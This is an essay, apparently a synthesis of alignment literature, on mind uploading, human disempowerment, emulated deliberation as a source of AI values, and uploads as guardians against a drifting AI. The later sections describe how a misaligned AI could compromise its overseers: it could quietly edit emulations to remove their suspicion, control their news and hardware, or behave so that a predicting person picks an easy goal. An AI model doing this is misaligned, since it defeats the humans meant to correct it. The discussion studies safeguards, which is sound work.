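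Owning assets may not protect people who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a pension fund grew by 5% a year while the world's wealth grew by 30%, after twenty years the fund would be 2.7 times as large, but its share of the world's wealth would be about a seventieth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI operations outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live.

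A government could tax the AI companies and pay everybody an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

All of this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example set in San Francisco in 2027. AI reservation systems make phantom restaurant bookings to guarantee their users a table, and the restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job perfectly, but hundreds of people can't get dinner even though there are empty tables.

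Much therefore depends on whom the superintelligence serves. If it serves humanity as a whole, and people want to keep control, it should help them keep it. If there are many AI systems, each loyal to a company, a ministry or a person, their combined actions could still take control away from people in general.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the change, such as protest movements and political conflict. People also respond to what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a population that expects to lose control to AI might cause an upheaval long before AI could.

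He is probably right that people would fight back. But a strike works only against an employer who needs workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could let a state stop unrest before it starts. Resistance would therefore have to succeed early and win protections that last after people lose their leverage.

People can also hand over decisions without losing control, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon operate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing whoever acts for them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent when people have lost their influence and every realistic way of getting it back, even if they are prosperous.

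### The argument for merging with machines

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in his essay *My techno-optimism* that people will have to merge with machines to keep any real control (Fortune, 2023).

Buterin first considers two ways of living with superintelligence that is separate from humans. One is to let a single organisation control it, but he doubts that people would trust any organisation that much. In all nine of his small online polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly over it. The other is to have many AI systems that keep each other in check, but he expects the strongest to improve itself and pull ahead of the rest. Ethereum's community reduced the share of its dominant software from over 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort, and Buterin doubts that anything could restore the balance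 once AI systems are more powerful than people. He thinks humans would be little more than pets even if the balance held.

He also expects that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. People using tools with their hands couldn't compete with it, so he wants to connect people to their tools more directly. Brain-computer interfaces could cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually uploading. If humans gave feedback at every step, they would have less reason to leave the planning to AI. *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise argues that people will need to fuse with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world.

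Uploading could close the speed gap in a way that implants can't. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed could sit through all 19 years of a week's negotiations. (At the fivefold limit that the 2026 LessWrong memo gives for current hardware, it would experience only five weeks, so this depends on much better computers.)

Thinking faster gives an upload more influence only if somebody has to listen to it. Employers may not need its labour, and a government that can do without biological citizens can probably do without digital ones. Buterin's essay also addresses a world in which nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. If people solve that problem, they may have better options than merging with AI or becoming its pets.

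### Uploads in competition with AI

In an open market, uploads would have to compete with AI that engineers designed for the job. An emulation has to reproduce a biological brain, including the parts that control breathing and balance, while an AI that drafts contracts doesn't have to. Faster chips would help both, so they wouldn't remove the AI's advantage.

If an upload needed ten times as much hardware as an AI to do the same work, and uploads had half of the world's hardware, they would do about 9% of the work. If they needed 1,000 times as much, they would do about 0.1%. The real overhead is unknown, but the memo's figures for writing a short document imply a ratio in the millions on today's machines. Engineers could reduce it, but after the easy reductions they would have to remove or redesign parts of the person.

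Competition would change uploads even without AI competitors. In the upload economy of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, most workers are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, and nobody else can compete with them.

An employer who can copy the best accountant in the world has no reason to hire the second best. The employer also saves money by choosing copies that want very little. An upload that works eight hours a day and keeps the other sixteen for itself costs three times as much per hour of work as a copy that the employer deletes at the end of its shift, so uploads that insist on having evenings, friends and a future would be too expensive to compete.

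Human minds would do the work in such an economy, but a few hundred people who were good at their jobs wouldn't represent the rest of humanity, and their copies would have little power of their own. If a copy joined a strike, its employer could delete it and restart a version saved the day before. Once AI became cheaper than the copies, even these few people would lose their place in the economy.

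Uploads could avoid this if they didn't have to earn their living. An upload with a secure income and its own hardware could take part in politics even if it performed badly as a worker. But its position would depend on the laws that protected its property, as a biological person's would.

### One upload, one vote

Laws that give every person equal rights rely on people being easy to count, and copying makes them hard to count. If an upload copied itself, and every copy did the same once an hour, there would be more than eight billion copies after 33 hours. The copies wouldn't all need to run at once, or for long. If running an upload costs $10 a day and voting takes a minute, each extra vote would cost about 0.7 cents, and somebody could outvote the world's present population for about $56 million.

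Roger Dearnaley proposes a remedy in *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong post from a series on AI and ethics. Society would assign votes and human rights per original biological individual. Someone who uploads destructively would pass on one vote and one set of human rights to the upload. Any copies of the upload would share that vote, as would the biological original if still alive. Dearnaley argues that this fits our sense of fairness, because uploads want the same things as other humans and the rule lets us count them.

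The post leaves open how copies should divide their vote. They could hold a ballot among themselves, but then whichever faction made the most copies would win. It might be better to let each copy divide only its own share. If Ruth branched into two, each Ruth would have half a vote. If the Ruth at home then branched again, her two copies would have a quarter each and the Ruth at sea would keep her half.

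This would stop anyone from gaining votes by copying, but it might seem less fair as time passed. After 400 years apart, the two Ruths would be as different as any two people. Each would still have only half a vote, while each child of a biological couple would get a full one.

Dearnaley's rule also divides moral worth among the copies, which is much harder to accept. If a person had a thousand copies, torturing one would count as only a thousandth as bad as torturing someone who had never been copied, even though the copy would feel just as much pain. Society can't sensibly split a right not to be tortured the way it can split a vote, so every copy would need full protection from cruelty.

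That protection costs money. If society guaranteed every copy enough computing time to go on living, people could impose unlimited costs on everyone else by making more copies. Without a guarantee, they could make copies who would soon run out of money and have to stop running. To avoid both problems, society could require people to provide for a copy before making it. At $10 a day and a 3% return, a deposit of about $122,000 would pay for a copy indefinitely. Ruth's existing property is simpler to deal with, since her copies could own it jointly or divide it, and copying herself wouldn't make her any richer.

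A commenter on the post doubts that fairness would lead society to give uploads equal votes, since societies have often excluded most of their members. Dearnaley replies that modern societies can't safely oppress a large class of people, because technology makes sabotage easier. The commenter answers that troublesome uploads could be powered down or copied less often. This is a serious problem for the idea that uploading preserves influence. The ability to cause trouble has helped biological people win rights, and an upload has that ability only while somebody keeps its computer running.

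### Relations between uploads and biological people

Suppose that uploads do keep their influence. It is still not clear that people who stay biological would benefit from this.

Dearnaley points out that having human values, as Stalin did, is very different from caring about other humans. An upload would keep the person's ambitions and grudges, and could then make itself far more capable than anyone else. In his example, somebody who raised their IQ to 1,000 would still be in trouble if another Stalin had reached 10,000. He doesn't expect such rulers to settle for virtual palaces, because people who want power want it over others.

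He therefore thinks aligned AI is the only solution to the problem of uploading, which reverses the hope that uploading would solve AI alignment. The society he describes would forbid some advantages of being digital or attach conditions to them. Uploads who wanted to enhance themselves might have to give up mental privacy, accept close supervision, or let engineers make them more altruistic first. An aligned legal system at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload would enforce the rules.

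Agar doubts that uploads could keep a stable social compact with biological humans whose mental abilities stay near the present range. He cites Francis Fukuyama, who connects liberal democracy with the rough equality of citizens' actual abilities. Agar thinks an agreement might survive a moderate, constant gap in ability, but probably not one that kept widening, because terms that suited both sides one year might look absurd to the uploads the next.

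James Hughes, whose view Agar describes, is more hopeful. He argues for a democratic transhumanism in which everyone is entitled to equal treatment as a person, however powerful they are. People already accept something like this, since they don't think an adult has more right to life than a baby, or expect the baby to defend its rights by force.

The example of the baby supports Hughes's view of what uploads should do, but gives less reason to expect that they would do it. Adults protect babies partly because they love particular ones. Uploads would also begin with biological parents and friends, but running at high speed would weaken these ties. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live 1,000 years for every year of her brother's life. If biological people took a year to decide something, she would have to wait 1,000 years for the decision unless she slowed down or paused.

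The speed that helps uploads keep up with AI also separates them from everyone else. If 1% of people uploaded and ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would do about ten times as much thinking as everyone else combined. Human minds as a group might keep their influence even as most people lost theirs. Buterin recognises that merging could give powerful people further advantages, which is one reason he wants an open-source movement to lead the work.

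A superintelligent enforcer could make Hughes's view more realistic than Agar expects. Agar considers an agreement that two unequal groups have to maintain on their own. If a third party is stronger than both groups and treats them fairly, unenhanced people don't need to match the uploads. But their protection then comes from the enforcer, which could protect them just as well if nobody had uploaded.

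### AI representatives

People might keep up with fast decisions by having AI act for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could advocate faithfully for people's interests and cope with competition better than people can. Each person might have a delegate that follows negotiations at machine speed, settles small matters and brings the important ones back to them.

An AI might represent a person better than an upload of that person would. Suppose Omar stays biological and sends an upload of himself to a week of negotiations at 1,000 times human speed. The upload comes back 19 years older. It may have made friends among the other negotiators, lost interest in Omar's town and made new plans. An AI representative needn't have a life of its own to protect, and could keep checking its decisions against what Omar wants now. If the AI isn't conscious, Omar could also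 dismiss it without wronging anybody, whereas the upload would be a person with a claim to part of his vote.

Still, a representative can't help a client whom nobody has to listen to. Its arguments would need the backing of secure legal rights, and biological people would probably need at least three kinds:

- **A share of the economy.** A right to a fixed sum would become less valuable relative to everything else, as the pension fund did. If people instead had a right to a fixed fraction of output, their income would grow a thousandfold when output did.
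- **Time to decide.** AI systems could handle a flood or an epidemic at full speed, but laws could require a year's wait before anybody changed the constitution or gave away land on another planet. Waiting would cost little when a decision could affect people for thousands of years.
- **Protection that rulers can't switch off.** Human soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. AI police and courts would have to be able to refuse them too, which means that they would have to be loyal to the law and not to whoever held office.

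Countries that waited might fall behind those that didn't, a risk Kulveit and colleagues warn of for limits on AI in general. The rules would therefore work best if the major powers adopted them together. Their AI systems might be able to negotiate and verify such an agreement more easily than human diplomats would.

Representatives also have weaknesses, since a client who approves everything they propose has very little influence left. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how teams of humans and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer expressed human values. Omar and his representative could become such a team if he signed whatever it gave him. To prevent this, the representative could offer him real alternatives, explain what he would lose under each, and sometimes ask him to decide before hearing its advice.

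AI representatives could also share the same faults. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. If a few companies also supplied everyone's representatives, a single flaw could misrepresent billions of people in the same direction, and their votes would no longer correct the mistake. People could reduce this risk by using systems from different developers and having each check the others.

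Loyal representatives could also behave like the restaurant bookers, each gaining a little for its client while making everyone worse off. They would need common rules and a way to make binding agreements. A superintelligence that cared about the overall result could design these, but people would have to be able to change them.

### What each arrangement requires of alignment

None of these arrangements removes the need for aligned AI, but they require different things of it.

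| Arrangement | What has to be aligned | What could happen if alignment is only partial |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads compete freely with AI | AI must respect the property and lives of people it doesn't need | Uploads lose their hardware, and biological people their land |
| Uploads and biological people live under enforced rules | A legal system more capable than any upload must treat both fairly | The enforcer favours one group, or a few people capture it |
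| AI representatives act for people with secure rights | Each representative must be loyal to its client, and courts and police to the law | A shared flaw goes unnoticed while people continue to vote |
| A superintelligence decides everything for people's good | It must understand what people want and keep caring about it | Nobody can correct its mistakes |

The first arrangement seems to require the least, because uploads can speak for themselves and nobody has to design a loyal representative for them. But they would be trying to keep their influence while competing with minds that were cheaper to run and might become much more capable. If those minds didn't respect the uploads' rights, thinking quickly wouldn't protect them.

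AI representatives require more careful engineering, but a person can use one without risking death and can replace it if it performs badly. People who can't or won't upload can also use them. If the AI is as well aligned as the substitution argument assumes, representatives and secure rights could give biological people most of the influence they might gain by uploading.

Omar's representative might get him everything he asked for, but he would not take part in the negotiations himself and would only hear about them afterwards. Anyone who wants to argue their own case as fast as the other participants would have to upload or persuade the others to slow down. An aligned AI could easily slow down for him, but uploads who had already joined the discussion might not want to. This reason to upload therefore becomes stronger for everyone else as more people upload.

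## Emulated human deliberation as a source of values

Omar's AI representative could ask him what he wanted, but on some questions he might not know. A superintelligence might ask people whether it should stop predators from killing other animals. Some would say yes because being eaten hurts, others would say no because predation is natural, and most have never thought about it for long. An AI that follows human values has to decide whether to act on the answers people give today or on the ones they would give after thinking properly.

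Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with an easier case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. To help people in the same way with the question about predators, the AI would have to know what they would think after learning a lot of biology, hearing the best arguments and changing their minds a few times.

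Idealised deliberation is what people would conclude if they could think longer, with better information and under good conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, uses it to define what an AI should aim for. The value of a possible world *w* is

*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

This specifies what the AI should look for, but not how to find it. One direct method would be to create emulated people who do the thinking.

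### What the procedure would involve

1. Choose the people who will deliberate.
2. Scan their brains and run the emulations somewhere comfortable, with company, a library and any facts they ask for.
3. Let them deliberate for as long as they need.
4. Have the AI treat their conclusions as the standard for what it should do.

In ten calendar years, deliberators running at 1,000 times human speed could think for 10,000 years, about twice the length of recorded history. At five times human speed, the limit given in the 2026 LessWrong memo, the same deliberation would take 2,000 calendar years. If each day of experience cost $10, a hundred people could deliberate for 10,000 years for about $3.7 billion. At the memo's price of $40,000 an hour, 10,000 years of deliberation by just one person would cost $3.5 trillion.

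While it waited, the AI could do whatever no sensible deliberation would oppose, such as curing malaria, and leave the predators alone.

This purpose requires less of uploading than the others do. An upload extends your life only if it is conscious and is you, but a deliberator only has to reach the conclusions that the original person would have reached, which an unconscious emulation could do just as well. Technicians could also scan volunteers after they died, so nobody would have to risk a healthy brain. A person who is certain that uploading is death could therefore still support it for this purpose.

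### Five proposals

The best-known proposals differ in who deliberates, and in whether anybody really does.

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI works out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The third condition can exclude a present desire. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. It then acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everybody might want not to become paperclips, while agreeing on much less beyond that. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point that would first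 work out what people would want in its place.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to define an AI's goal precisely in terms of emulated human deliberation. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay critical of the proposal, researchers make a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment in which that brain reflects on the good for centuries. The AI's goal is whatever utility function, or scoring rule for possible worlds, the person would produce at the end. The researchers only have to write the definition, and the AI then reasons about what it implies. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously specified a precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible.

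Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) replaces the centuries with short periods. A real person receives a file containing a question and has a fixed time, perhaps a week, to write an answer. The AI must work out what this person would have written if the file had contained a different question. An imagined answer can include notes for another imagined week, so a long deliberation can consist of many short ones.

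In the long reflection, an idea associated with the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction. Living people would then argue about values for as long as necessary before doing anything irreversible, so the idea does not require emulation.

Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* comes closest to uploading. He proposes an AI that learns to emulate one person and then acts as that person would, so nobody has to give a separate machine a complete list of values. Wyeth doesn't believe that humanity as a whole has shared values. He wants each AI aligned with one individual, leaving people to settle their disagreements among themselves.

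| Proposal | Who deliberates | What guides the AI | Does anyone run the people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | Everyone alive, extrapolated together | Wishes on which most would agree | No, the AI predicts them and tries not to create conscious copies |
| Indirect normativity | One person, for centuries | The utility function they would choose | Not necessarily, since the AI can reason about the definition |
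| QACI | One person, in short intervals | Answers they would have given | Not necessarily, for the same reason |
| Long reflection | Living people | What they decide | The people are alive, and emulation is optional |
| Uploading with more steps | One person for each AI | The emulation's own judgement | Yes |

"Not necessarily" still allows for emulation. An AI whose goal depends on what somebody would say after centuries of thought has a strong reason to find out accurately, and it might run an emulation of that person to do so unless its designers rule this out.

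A participant in *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes the odd position of the person in Christiano's definition: "You are living in its goal definition, and your decisions determine AGI's values." Such a person would naturally want to predict what the AI would do with each possible goal. But then the AI might have a reason to behave in ways that, when predicted, would lead the person to choose an easy goal. The person could avoid this by refusing to think about the AI at all, though that would make it harder to choose well.

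### Running the deliberation or predicting it

The main objection to running emulated people is that a superintelligence could predict the outcome of their deliberation instead. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's definition to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The comparison is useful because prediction works for some questions about this number and not for others. Mathematicians can estimate the number extremely accurately without counting, since roughly one in 9 × 10²⁹ numbers of that size is prime. But nobody knows whether it is odd or even, and finding out would probably require something close to an exact count.

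Almost every deliberation might reach the same verdict on predators, as with the size of the total. Or the verdict might depend on details that only a full run would reveal, as with whether the total is odd.

Yudkowsky expects large groups to be easier to predict than individuals. He imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something. This can be possible even when the AI predicts each person poorly. If 80% of people would say yes, and the AI's guess about any one person is right only 70% of the time, it will guess yes for about 62% of them. An AI that knew its own error rate could use its guesses about a million people to estimate the true 80% to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

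That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but people who deliberate together hear the same arguments. If somebody found a powerful new argument in year 6,000 that the AI hadn't foreseen, the AI could be wrong about everyone at once. However, a superintelligence would probably think of the argument long before any human did. It would then only have to predict how people would react, which is a much smaller problem.

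A good enough prediction might also require a conscious simulation, which would defeat the purpose of predicting the deliberation instead of running it. Yudkowsky answers that we imagine other people all the time without creating them. He admits that a ban on conscious simulations might limit the AI's accuracy and bias the results. In one of his examples, the AI would need to know what makes a simulation conscious before it could safely simulate people thinking about that question.

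Biological people could also do the deliberating, though more slowly. At Bostrom's mean lifespan of 1,400 years, 10,000 years is about seven consecutive rejuvenated lives. They might need much less time if an AI found the relevant facts, pointed out contradictions and argued each side well. Whether the delay matters depends on the question. People could spend 500 years on a constitution for the distant future and lose little, but if they took that long to conclude that predation should stop, an enormous number of animals would die in the meantime. An advantage of deliberating this way is that living people could watch the first results and change their minds, and they wouldn't have to accept the verdict of strangers who had spent 10,000 subjective years deliberating apart from them.

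Technicians could restart emulated people from the same point and change one condition, such as the order of the arguments or who chairs the discussion, which is impossible with living people. If thirty runs under varied conditions all reached the same conclusion, the technicians could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such runs would reach a different one. A superintelligence that predicted well could also vary the conditions, so emulation keeps this advantage over prediction only while people have reason to doubt the superintelligence's predictions.

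### Whether there is a fact to predict

Some people reject prediction altogether because they think the AI has nothing to find until the person has done the thinking. This view came up in the discussion under Wyeth's essay.

Human values include moods, drives, half-formed intuitions and preferences that contradict each other. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. An AI choosing the holiday she would like best would have to reverse one of these preferences, and which one it reversed would determine the city she visited.

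A commenter under Wyeth's essay described two views about such cases. On the first view, there are facts about the right way to turn vague or circular preferences into definite ones. These would be facts about how to interpret people, and need not include facts about what everybody should value. A superintelligence could discover them and apply them to Francene without running her. On the second view, no such facts exist. Francene has to think until she makes up her mind, and whatever she settles on is what she values. The commenter suggested that running the person might then be the only option.

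Wyeth accepted the second view. He added that a person's values are probably about as complex as their mind, so working them out exactly pretty much means running the mind.

This argument assumes both that there are no facts about interpretation and that there is no shortcut for predicting where Francene's deliberation would end. Even if only Francene's own thinking can settle what she values, what she would say at the end is still an ordinary fact about her, and an AI could predict it if there were a shortcut. Wyeth appeals to complexity to rule out shortcuts, but a complex system can have simple behaviour. For example, if Francene's oldest friend lives in New York, an AI needn't model all of her memories to predict that she will choose New York.

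The commenter also pointed out that the first view could instead favor an AI over an emulation. If there is a correct way to complete someone's values, an emulation of that person might lack the philosophical ability to find it, or simply not care, and would then be a worse guide than an AI that knew the right method. Wyeth replied that his plan would still work as long as some uploads found the answer or built an AI that could. This did not reassure the commenter, because the other uploads might do terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies before anyone corrected them.

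Neither of them had evidence that would settle the question, and philosophers have long disagreed about it. The commenter preferred pausing AI development until people understood how philosophical progress works. After aligned superintelligence arrives, the most useful question to ask it may be whether such facts exist. But if it answers no, people would have to trust its philosophy before they could decide how far to trust it.

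### Where the starting conditions decide the answer

Carlsmith had long found it plausible that you should value what an idealised version of you would value. In his essay, he explains why he came to doubt that this gives a single answer.

The order in which people hear arguments could change where their deliberation ends. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors and everyone who reads it is glad they did. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether an ideal deliberation would include the book. She might call it brainwashing now, but would call it insight after reading it. If a deliberation had just ten points at which the first of two arguments to be heard won permanently, it could reach 1,024 different conclusions.

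The setting could also affect the outcome. In another of Carlsmith's examples, people who spend time in machines that produce bliss come to think that nothing else is as good. Deliberators with access to such machines might recommend them for everyone, which deliberators without access might never consider. The procedure's comfortable surroundings matter too, because people who haven't been ill or poor for 3,000 years might no longer think illness and poverty very important.

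Choosing whom to upload raises a different problem. Wyeth suggested choosing the first uploads for their philosophical competence. The commenter replied that this would select too many atheists, and that much of humanity would object. Random selection is fairer, but a random panel of ten has about an 11% chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by a fifth of humanity. CEV avoids this by including everyone, but Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to leave out the other 20%. He would not rig the starting rules to prevent this, because he thinks programmers who did so would be taking over the world.

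Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing the best conditions for deliberation. If the deliberators use the procedure they favour now, they can't discover that it was a mistake. If they use the one they would favour after deliberating, a bad procedure could easily qualify, because somebody brainwashed into loving paperclips would also approve of the brainwashing. There is also no obvious limit to how much deliberation to use. If ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for a billion, and each larger deliberation might find errors in the smaller one.

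The conclusions of emulated deliberation might be impossible to judge. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This version says the patterns are something like happiness, but probably not conscious. The present Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies. The other version tells him this would be a ridiculous mistake, and he has no independent standard for deciding who is right.

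Deliberation can still be useful. Carlsmith thinks his idealised selves might disagree about a great deal and still agree that he shouldn't torture cats or spend his life eating bricks. Repeated runs would help separate the conclusions that almost every version reaches from those that depend on the order of the reading list. If 29 out of 30 runs opposed exterminating wolves but the runs split evenly on changing what wolves eat, the AI would learn that deliberation gives a consistent answer to the first question but not the second.

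Carlsmith answers that idealised selves can advise you, but you choose whom to listen to, and that choice partly creates your values. If he is right, an emulation of your deliberation has no more authority than an accurate prediction of it. The emulation's choice would create its own values, and you would still have to decide whether to share them. A reader of his essay adds that deferring to a long deliberation is most attractive to people who are unsure what they value. People with firm convictions could lose something they care about because the outcome of the deliberation is partly arbitrary.

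### Ten thousand years of value drift

Long deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, so the deliberators' values will change. This might be because they learned something or because of value drift.

By Gustafsson and Kosonen's formula, if 99.9% of a person's psychology carries over each year, less than 0.005% of the link to the original person remains after 10,000 years. If 99.99% carries over each year, about 37% remains.

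Leake's short intervals largely avoid this. If the AI built 10,000 years of thought out of separate weeks, it would need about 520,000 of them, and each would begin with the same person in the same state, with longer notes to read. But nobody in such a chain could spend ten years becoming good at a subject, so insights that depend on long experience, or on thinking about a question for decades, might never appear.

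People usually approve of how their values have changed, which Wyeth takes as some reassurance. Another commenter guessed that only about a tenth of this approval reflects what people's earlier selves would have said. With emulations, technicians could check what earlier selves would say by saving copies of the deliberators every century and showing those copies each new conclusion with the arguments for it.

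Yudkowsky offers a useful scale for how far a conclusion is from people's current views. People accept a conclusion at a short distance as soon as someone explains it. They accept one at a medium distance after a long education, and then find it obvious. They find one at a long distance incomprehensible. A conclusion that the saved versions came to accept after study would look like learning, but one that still baffled them after a year of explanation might be either drift or wisdom. The original deliberators might be appalled by the final conclusions even if each century's deliberators approved of the next century's.

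Giving the earliest selves a veto isn't a good solution either. Yudkowsky asks what Americans of 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. He thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether ending slavery had been wise if it led to that. He considers appointing a Last Judge, an unusually tolerant person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

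He also suggested giving distant selves more power to forbid than to command, although he came to doubt that the rule belonged in CEV's starting design. The rule makes use of a long deliberation without giving control of the world to people who have become strangers to us. If those distant selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't make people fill their lives with it, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In the predator case, an incomprehensible verdict in favour of wolves would be a weak reason to breed more of them but a good reason not to wipe them out.

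### What the deliberators would be owed

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Emulated deliberators could raise both dangers. Because a superintelligence would act on their conclusions, people outside the emulation would want to watch them closely, isolate them from anyone who might bribe them, and pause or restart them if something went wrong. If the deliberators are conscious, these precautions would amount to imprisoning them.

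A volunteer's consent before the scan helps only up to a point, even though the emulation would remember giving it. Nobody can foresee what they will want in 3,000 years, and one promise made at forty is a poor reason to hold anyone to a task for that long.

The short intervals and repeated runs that make the results more reliable also create more people. If the AI actually ran each of Leake's 520,000 weeks, each would end with a person who might want to keep living. Keeping them all running indefinitely would cost about $64 billion, at the earlier figure of about $122,000 per upload. Technicians could pause them instead, which would be cheaper but would leave the decision about their future to somebody else.

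At a minimum, the deliberators should be free to leave. That would affect the result, because those who stayed would be unusually willing to keep debating ethics. If one in a thousand left each year, a million deliberators would shrink to about 45 after 10,000 years. Newcomers could replace those who left and restore some variety, but they would first have to read the records of several thousand years of deliberation.

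## Uploaded people as a safeguard if aligned AI fails or drifts

Emulated deliberators are useful only while the AI acts on their conclusions, but uploads might also help if an AI that once served people well stops doing so. Its makers may have got its goals slightly wrong, or the goals may have shifted over centuries of learning and redesign. Biological people might notice too late. An inquiry that takes them five years would take uploads running at 1,000 times human speed less than two days. On this argument, capable uploads could judge what the AI was doing and correct it in time.

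Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* makes a related proposal for the period before superintelligence. It suggests making a human upload the "AI nanny", which would watch over the world and stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came up with the idea of an AI nanny, but his version would itself be superintelligent and therefore hard to control. The candidate for uploading could spend years studying moral philosophy, programming and AI safety before the scan. The upload also couldn't easily redesign itself, because its program would take up about 10¹⁵ bytes and its working memory would be no larger than ours.

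After the transition, uploads would have to correct an AI far more capable than they are. The limits that make Turchin's upload safe would also weaken its ability to do so.

### When the safeguard would be worth having

Uploads with enough power to correct an AI could also do a lot of harm. Let *a* be the chance that the AI fails, *s* the chance that independent uploads would put it right, *c* the chance that the same failure has compromised them, and *h* the chance that they cause a new disaster. If both kinds of disaster are equally bad, and all the figures cover the same period, the safeguard helps when

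*a* × *s* × (1 − *c*) > *h*.

Suppose *a* is 2%, *s* is 50% and *c* is 60%. The uploads would then prevent a disaster 0.4% of the time, so *h* must stay below 0.4%. This limit would rise to 0.9% if *c* were 10% and fall to 0.05% if *c* were 95%.

A more reliable AI lowers the limit on *h*. If *a* is 0.1% and the other figures stay the same, *h* has to be below one in 5,000. The safeguard therefore appeals most to people who distrust the AI, but they also have the most reason to distrust uploads it made.

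The value of the safeguard also depends on how long the uploads serve. Suppose that nearly all of the 2% risk falls in the first ten years after the transition, and that the uploads have a 0.01% chance each year of abusing their position. Over those ten years *h* is about 0.1%, well within the limit. If the uploads keep their position for a century, *h* grows to about 1% and they do more harm than good. The safeguard is therefore harder to justify against an AI that drifts slowly, because the uploads would have to guard against it for much longer than ten years.

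### How one failure could reach both

A value of 60% for *c* may be reasonable even for people whose job is to be independent, because after the transition the AI would probably have designed the scanners, written the emulation software and built the computers. If the AI had come to value contentment more than honesty, it might compare new emulations with the people they came from, treat a suspicious temperament as a scanning error and correct it. The uploads would still feel like themselves and would see nothing wrong with the AI.

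An AI that hosts the uploads has further influence over them, because it supplies their surroundings and most of their news and could pause them. Depending on it would also give them a reason to approve of it, like an auditor whose only client is the company under audit.

If the software, the hardware and the news each had an independent one-in-four chance of passing on the fault, the chance that at least one did would be

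1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

Getting one of the three from an independent supplier would reduce this to 44%. Adding more uploads that run on the same software wouldn't reduce it.

Institutions could give the uploads some independence from the AI. A public trust could own the uploads' computers and pay for them from a fund that the AI doesn't control. Citizens could choose the candidates for uploading by election or lottery, so that the AI didn't pick its own judges. But human engineers probably couldn't check emulation software that a superintelligence had written. A second superintelligence could check the software or write its own. If the second AI were trustworthy, though, it could also check the first one directly, leaving the uploads less to do.

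The timing of the failure also affects *c*. If the AI's goals were wrong from the start, every upload it made is suspect. If its goals drifted over three centuries, uploads from the first few years may be sound, and copies saved then would be free of its later influence.

### What the guardians might do

Uploads would keep human values, but Dearnaley sets a much higher standard for alignment in *3. Uploading*. A fully aligned agent would want only what was best for the people it served, and would care about its own survival only in order to serve them. Even very good parents aren't that selfless. Societies have police and locks because people's consciences are only moderately reliable, and Dearnaley thinks even a very moral person with superhuman powers might become an autocrat who micromanaged everyone else.

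He adds that uploads wouldn't be aligned with one another either. That could be useful in a group of guardians, since they might stop each other's abuses. If 2% of people are psychopaths, a random group of fifty has about a 64% chance of including at least one, but almost no chance of having a psychopathic majority. A group gives much less protection against something that all its members want, such as staying in power.

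Dearnaley notes that dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to do so safely. He has wondered whether the world would be better off with a luxurious witness protection programme for them. Guardians could be promised a similarly comfortable retirement from the start, so that they would be less tempted to cling to office. At the earlier figure of about $122,000 to keep an upload running indefinitely, retiring a thousand guardians every ten years would cost about $12 million a year.

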